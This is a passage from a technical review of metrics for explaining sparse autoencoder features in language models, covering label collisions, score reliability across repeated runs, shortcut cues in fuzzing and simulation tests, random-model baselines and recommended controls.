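Some of this disagreement comes from flaws in the other measures. Chanin found that SCR and TPP scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 features, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations from known features, making it possible to check directly how well an SAE has recovered them. With ten features removed, TPP did not correlate with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. SCR did, with a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a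 perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Conflicts between detection and these two measures are therefore weak evidence against detection. Detection could not be tested in the same way because the artificial data contain no text to explain.

Chanin also tested how well the *SAEBench* measures agree with each other, leaving out the noisiest. For four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between two measures was 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design, it was 0.08, so their rankings were almost unrelated. Chanin trained each variant three times and found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven concern reconstruction, two are versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and one comes from RAVEL; detection was again not among them. The correlations are imprecise because each group had only four SAEs, but most published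 improvements to SAEs are small changes like those between the Matryoshka variants.

### One explanation for many features

In the example of the four "stop" features, every explanation was true, but none identified its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* measures how often this happens in a set of 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, which Marks and colleagues had labeled by hand for an earlier study. There were only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" came from 18 layers. Some had notes that distinguished them, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", but a pipeline that keeps only the label would lose those notes.

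The paper expresses the loss in bits. If *N* is the number of features and *n*ₐ the number with label *a*, the information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels supply 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are the same as in a choice among about seven equally likely features.

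Scores for single explanations don't measure whether an explanation distinguishes its feature from others in the dictionary. If two features are active on the same test passages and have the same explanation, a detection test has the same inputs for both and should give them the same score, which could be high. Fuzzing and simulation have the same limitation. An intervention test could separate two such features if they had different effects, but several features with similar effects could all get top scores with the same explanation. A dictionary could therefore have an excellent average score even if its explanations were useless for finding a particular feature.

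The figure of 82% probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels concern singular or plural nouns and verbs, so the set covers a narrow range of subjects in unusual depth. It also pools features from two models and many layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. More than half of the repeated labels appear in more than one layer. Repeated labels are a more serious fault within one dictionary, as with ten features from a single site that all have the label "she".

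The labels are also short, averaging three words. The paper predicts that machine-written explanations would collide even more often but does not test any. Explanations like those from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline are usually much longer, so exact matches should be rarer. Counting identical strings would then miss explanations that are worded differently but fit the same passages.

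## Tests of the scores themselves: repeated runs, empty controls and random models

Two scores can rank explanations differently because of noise, or because a score partly reflects how a program built the test. Researchers can measure the noise by repeating an evaluation and seeing how much the scores change. They can also remove the explanation to see how much of a score depends on it, or replace the model with a random one to see how much depends on what the model has learned.

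### Repeating an evaluation

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored the same SAE features several times, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The features came from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. There were four kinds of change:

- Corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- Draw: five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate a feature most, with a new explanation each time.
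- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- Wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity measure from *FADE*. The results therefore do not cover the intervention score.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how well features keep their scores when something changes:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

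The first variance is between different features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. The ICC is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time, and 0 if one run tells you nothing about a feature's score in the next. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.5 is poor. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
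|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affects simulation or detection scores, but changing the passages affects every score a great deal. Some of the effect of switching corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for code could deserve a different score on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain why scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

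The effect of the draw is harder to justify. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across those draws, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. When features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity, the top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random sets would. Two random sets of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average.

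### Where the noise comes from

Much of this comes from the small number of passages in each test. The detection test had ten activating and ten random passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. For Pythia, the average score across the five draws was about 0.62. A scorer that accepted 24% of activating passages and no random ones would also average 0.62, with a sampling error of √(0.24 × 0.76/10)/2, or about 0.07. The standard deviation between features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so sampling error alone could produce all the apparent differences between features. With the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used, the sampling error would be 0.02.

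The average simulation score over all the Pythia features also varied between the five draws, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the program had drawn each feature's passages independently, averages over more than 200 features should have differed by only a few hundredths. The Apertus averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, almost the same sequence. Something about each draw must have affected all the features in both models, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list.

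The ICC for draws treats such a shared shift as disagreement within each feature, which can make the ICC negative. The published averages and standard deviations imply that removing the shift would raise the simulation ICC to roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* interprets the negative values as rankings less consistent than chance, but with the shift removed, the scores would be very unreliable without being worse than chance.

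The simulation results may also not apply to OpenAI's method. The published prompt calls for one number per text instead of one per token. If the program used that prompt as printed, each correlation was calculated from only a few numbers.

A shared shift is worse for comparisons of dictionaries than noise in individual features, because averaging over 250 features mostly cancels independent errors but not a shared shift. A researcher who scored one dictionary on the third draw and an identical one on the fifth would find a gap of about 0.65 in average simulation score.

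### Noise in comparisons of SAE designs

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also compared three SAE designs with the rest of the pipeline fixed. It reports the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For Pythia, the standard ReLU SAEs scored higher than the Matryoshka SAEs on simulation, by a *d* of 0.44, and on purity, by 0.10. Matryoshka scored higher by 0.01 on fuzzing and, as the published averages imply, by about 0.19 on detection.

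With about 250 features per SAE, the sampling error of *d* is around 0.09, so the simulation gap is too large for the choice of features to explain. The gap could still depend on the passages, because the comparison used only one draw of them.

The Apertus results look like an even clearer conflict. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, came last on simulation and first on detection:

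| Apertus SAE | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Standard | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| BatchTopK, in the explainer experiment | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the same BatchTopK dictionary with the same corpus and explainer, but its scores come from the experiment that compared explainers. In that experiment, they are almost identical to Matryoshka's. The conflict therefore probably comes from which features or passages were tested rather than from the SAE design.

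The four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance in every score than SAE design did. SAE design accounted for at most 15% according to the detailed results, or 11% according to the paper's main text. The comparison covered only three designs, and SAEs that differ more might produce larger gaps, but a single run could not reliably detect a small improvement.

### How noise changes a correlation

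Noise also limits how strongly two scores can correlate, an effect called attenuation. If the two scores have independent errors, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation the scores would have without errors, and *R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are their reliabilities, which an ICC estimates. Two scores with a reliability of 0.5 cannot correlate above 0.5, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

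In Paulo and colleagues' study of 800 explanations, simulation and detection scores had a correlation of 0.44. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, their correlation without measurement error would be 0.88, and most of the disagreement would be noise. If both had a reliability of 0.9, it would be 0.49, and most of the disagreement would be real. The ICCs above come from much smaller tests, so we can't use them to tell which is closer to the truth.

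Errors are not always independent. An unusually easy set of passages can raise a feature's detection and fuzzing scores together. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*ₑ, the formula becomes

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{R_x R_y} + \rho_e\sqrt{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}$$

Suppose two scores each have a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at 0.4 without errors, and have errors that correlate at 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.5, with 0.2 coming from the error-free correlation and 0.3 from the correlated errors, so noise makes the scores look more alike than they are. This may have contributed to the correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, since Paulo and colleagues scored both on the same mix of passages.

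*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that fuzzing is unreliable under every change, with ICCs between 0.02 and 0.35. Yet in Paulo and colleagues' data, fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.69. If errors are independent, the formula implies that this correlation requires fuzzing to have a reliability of at least 0.69², or 0.48, even if the human ratings contained no error. The lower end of the correlation's confidence interval, 0.55, would still require at least 0.30.

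Fuzzing probably worked much better in Paulo and colleagues' study, where its median scores were 0.73 and 0.76, than in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, where its averages were 0.51 to 0.57 and guessing gives 0.5. When a scorer is close to guessing, the differences between features are mostly noise, which would also explain why fuzzing was so sensitive to paraphrasing. Paulo and colleagues also used far more passages. Their raters and scorer judged the same explanation, so differences in explanation quality counted as signal, whereas each draw in the draw experiment brought a new explanation, so those differences counted as noise. The low ICCs are therefore good evidence against the fuzzing test in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* but weak evidence against fuzzing in general.

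### A rule that never reads the explanation

A repeatable score can still be a poor measure of the explanation. Chen showed this using fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. In each run, a language model judged 20 activating snippets and five non-activating ones. The models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838 over 1,001 runs, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens, without using the explanation, reached 0.969.

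The rule works because the program marks the two kinds of snippet differently. In an activating snippet, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation. In a non-activating snippet, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the program leaves unmarked in activating snippets. As a result, non-activating snippets have 3.6 marks on average, while activating snippets have 1.9.

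The counting rule answers "no" when a snippet has exactly the fixed number of marks and "yes" otherwise. In one run, every non-activating snippet had two marks and every activating snippet had one, so the rule classified all 25 correctly.

Chen gave the rule this fixed number, which a scorer would not know. A version that infers it from the largest number of marks in the run reached 0.905. On 500 new GPT-2 features, this version reached 0.902, while the language models reached 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, its lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the scorer's public code. The code reproduced the stored order of the snippets in every run, which makes the reconstruction credible.

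There is a simple limit on what any rule based on marks can achieve:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating snippets. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if 60% of activating snippets have one mark and 40% have two, while all non-activating snippets have two, TV is 0.6 and the best possible rule scores 0.8.

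To remove the cue, Chen gave each non-activating snippet the mark positions of an activating snippet of the same length. With these matched marks, the counting rule's score dropped to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so it evidently had not depended on the marks. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher with matched marks.

The result therefore calls for caution in reading the score, but it doesn't prove that the scorers used the shortcut. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is less impressive given that a rule with no access to the explanation or the text can get 0.97 on the same snippets. The problem also affects the current version of EleutherAI's Delphi software, which always marks the same position in non-activating passages. A rule that checks this position scores 0.978.

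### Shortcuts in simulation

Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 snippets to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91% of activating snippets. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average simulation score of 0.73. To remove this cue, Chen cut the 49-feature set described earlier into 64-token windows at random positions, and the same prediction scored 0.003. On that set, the scorer Jev got 0.331 with each feature's own explanation and 0.013 with another feature's, so its score must have depended on the explanations.

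Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature in the stored snippets. On new features, it scored 0.526 with explanations. When trained and tested without them, it still reached 83% of that score (0.438) from text and position alone.

The order of passages in OpenAI's neuron data is a different cue, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in these passages and 0 for all others scores 0.227, higher than the 0.160 scored by GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it could not have used this shortcut.

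The split into within-passage and between-passage parts, explained earlier, is useful here for comparing scorers. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 0.160:

| | Difference, Jev minus GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Within passages | 0.010 |
| Between passages | 0.027 |
| Total simulation score | 0.037 |

Almost three quarters of Jev's lead comes from recognizing passages, which a detection test could have measured with far less computation. When Chen used Spearman correlations instead, Jev no longer led, scoring 0.074 to GPT-4's 0.083.

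### Whether the shortcuts change rankings

A shortcut that raised every score equally would leave the rankings intact. Chen tested whether the shortcut had changed them by using Jev's simulation score to rank 49 features, once on the stored snippets and once on the randomly cut windows. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The stored-snippet ranking had a weaker correlation, 0.51, with how well each feature suited the ninth-token shortcut. Under criteria fixed in advance, these results did not count as evidence that the shortcut had distorted the ranking.

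It is unclear whether the test would have detected a distortion. Chen added an artificial position cue to half the features, and the test detected harm in none of 200 trials. However, the cue raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so the test had little to detect.

Chen found similar evidence when rescoring two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, one with 16,000 features and one with 131,000. Paulo and colleagues had found that the larger one scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing. With the original marks, Chen's scorer instead put the smaller one ahead by 0.025, with an interval that included zero. Matching the marks changed this gap by only 0.004. The marks therefore made little difference for this scorer, but the experiment does not confirm the published order. None of these tests shows that published orderings are wrong.

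### Random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanations can score well even when the model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had the trained weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

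In the largest model, the fuzzing AUROC of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. But AUROC was close to 0.5, the chance level, in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation. The trained and random versions differed more in small models such as Pythia-70M, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random models with a single layer.

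A random model can produce features that are easy to explain because it preserves some of the structure of its input. Suppose the state is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** lists the few concepts present and *D* contains their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *W***x** = (*WD*)**z**. This changes the directions but not which concepts are present, so an SAE may still be able to separate them. The model's other operations complicate this, and Heap and colleagues do not establish the exact mechanism.

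They did find one clear difference between the two kinds of feature. For each feature, they measured how its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where *p*ₜ is token *t*'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest passages. With base-2 logarithms, a feature active only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low.

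The high scores for random models may well be correct. If a feature responds only to the word *stop*, then "the word *stop*" is a perfect explanation and should score highly on fuzzing. But a high average doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. A dictionary of single-word features could score higher than one with more abstract features that are harder to describe.

### Random features

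*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, the study sampled 200 features from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and judged 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature, much as in detection. Average accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting directions. Both figures come from a single run.

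The "close to random" constraint still left a lot of room for learning. It required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) could come from training. The encoder, which determines which text activates a feature, was also free to learn. Constraining only the decoder should therefore do little to lower an input-based score.

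Fixing the encoder at random values is a more relevant test, and it had a much larger effect. Only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues also found low scores for SAEs left at their random initialization. Both results are consistent with those of Heap and colleagues, who randomized the model but trained the whole SAE. Together, these experiments suggest that high input-based scores require an encoder fitted to the data, but not a model that has learned much.

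Korznikov and colleagues found similar problems with other measures. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others, the SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. With completely random decoder directions, the score was 0.57 to 0.62. Intervening on the model therefore doesn't guarantee that a test will distinguish trained directions from nearly random ones, although RAVEL did distinguish them from completely random ones.

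### Controls for a trustworthy comparison

Repeated draws are the most basic control. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends reporting an ICC of at least 0.5, and an overlap between the top features in different draws of at least twice the chance level. If one draw is too noisy, averaging several will help. With independent errors, the reliability of an average over *k* draws is

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

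Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18 for a single draw. Five draws would raise the reliability to about 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14. Two dictionaries being compared should also share a corpus, sampling procedure, explainer and scorer, so that a shift affecting every feature is less likely to be mistaken for a difference between them.

Other controls test whether the score depends on the explanation. A feature's real explanation should score higher than the best rule that ignores explanations on the same passages, and another feature's explanation should not. Chen requires both results before treating a score as evidence about an explanation, and also recommends using matched marks, cutting windows randomly and reporting the within-passage part of simulation separately. These controls do not detect whether a metric barely penalizes explanations for being too broad or too narrow.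 The missing-labels and extra-labels tests are designed to detect that.

To support a claim about what a model has learned, a researcher needs a baseline score from an SAE trained in the same way on a model with random weights. The difference between the trained and random models' scores is the useful result, preferably reported with a measure of how abstract the features are. For intervention scores, the closest equivalents to this baseline are random directions and shuffled explanations at equal steering strength, as in Paulo and colleagues' experiment.

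Most of these tests are affordable for detection. At the estimated price for Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 500 features in five draws, with both real and shuffled explanations, would cost about $29 per dictionary, compared with about $935 for token-by-token simulation. Training another SAE on a randomized model would add to the cost, but every score could use the same baseline.
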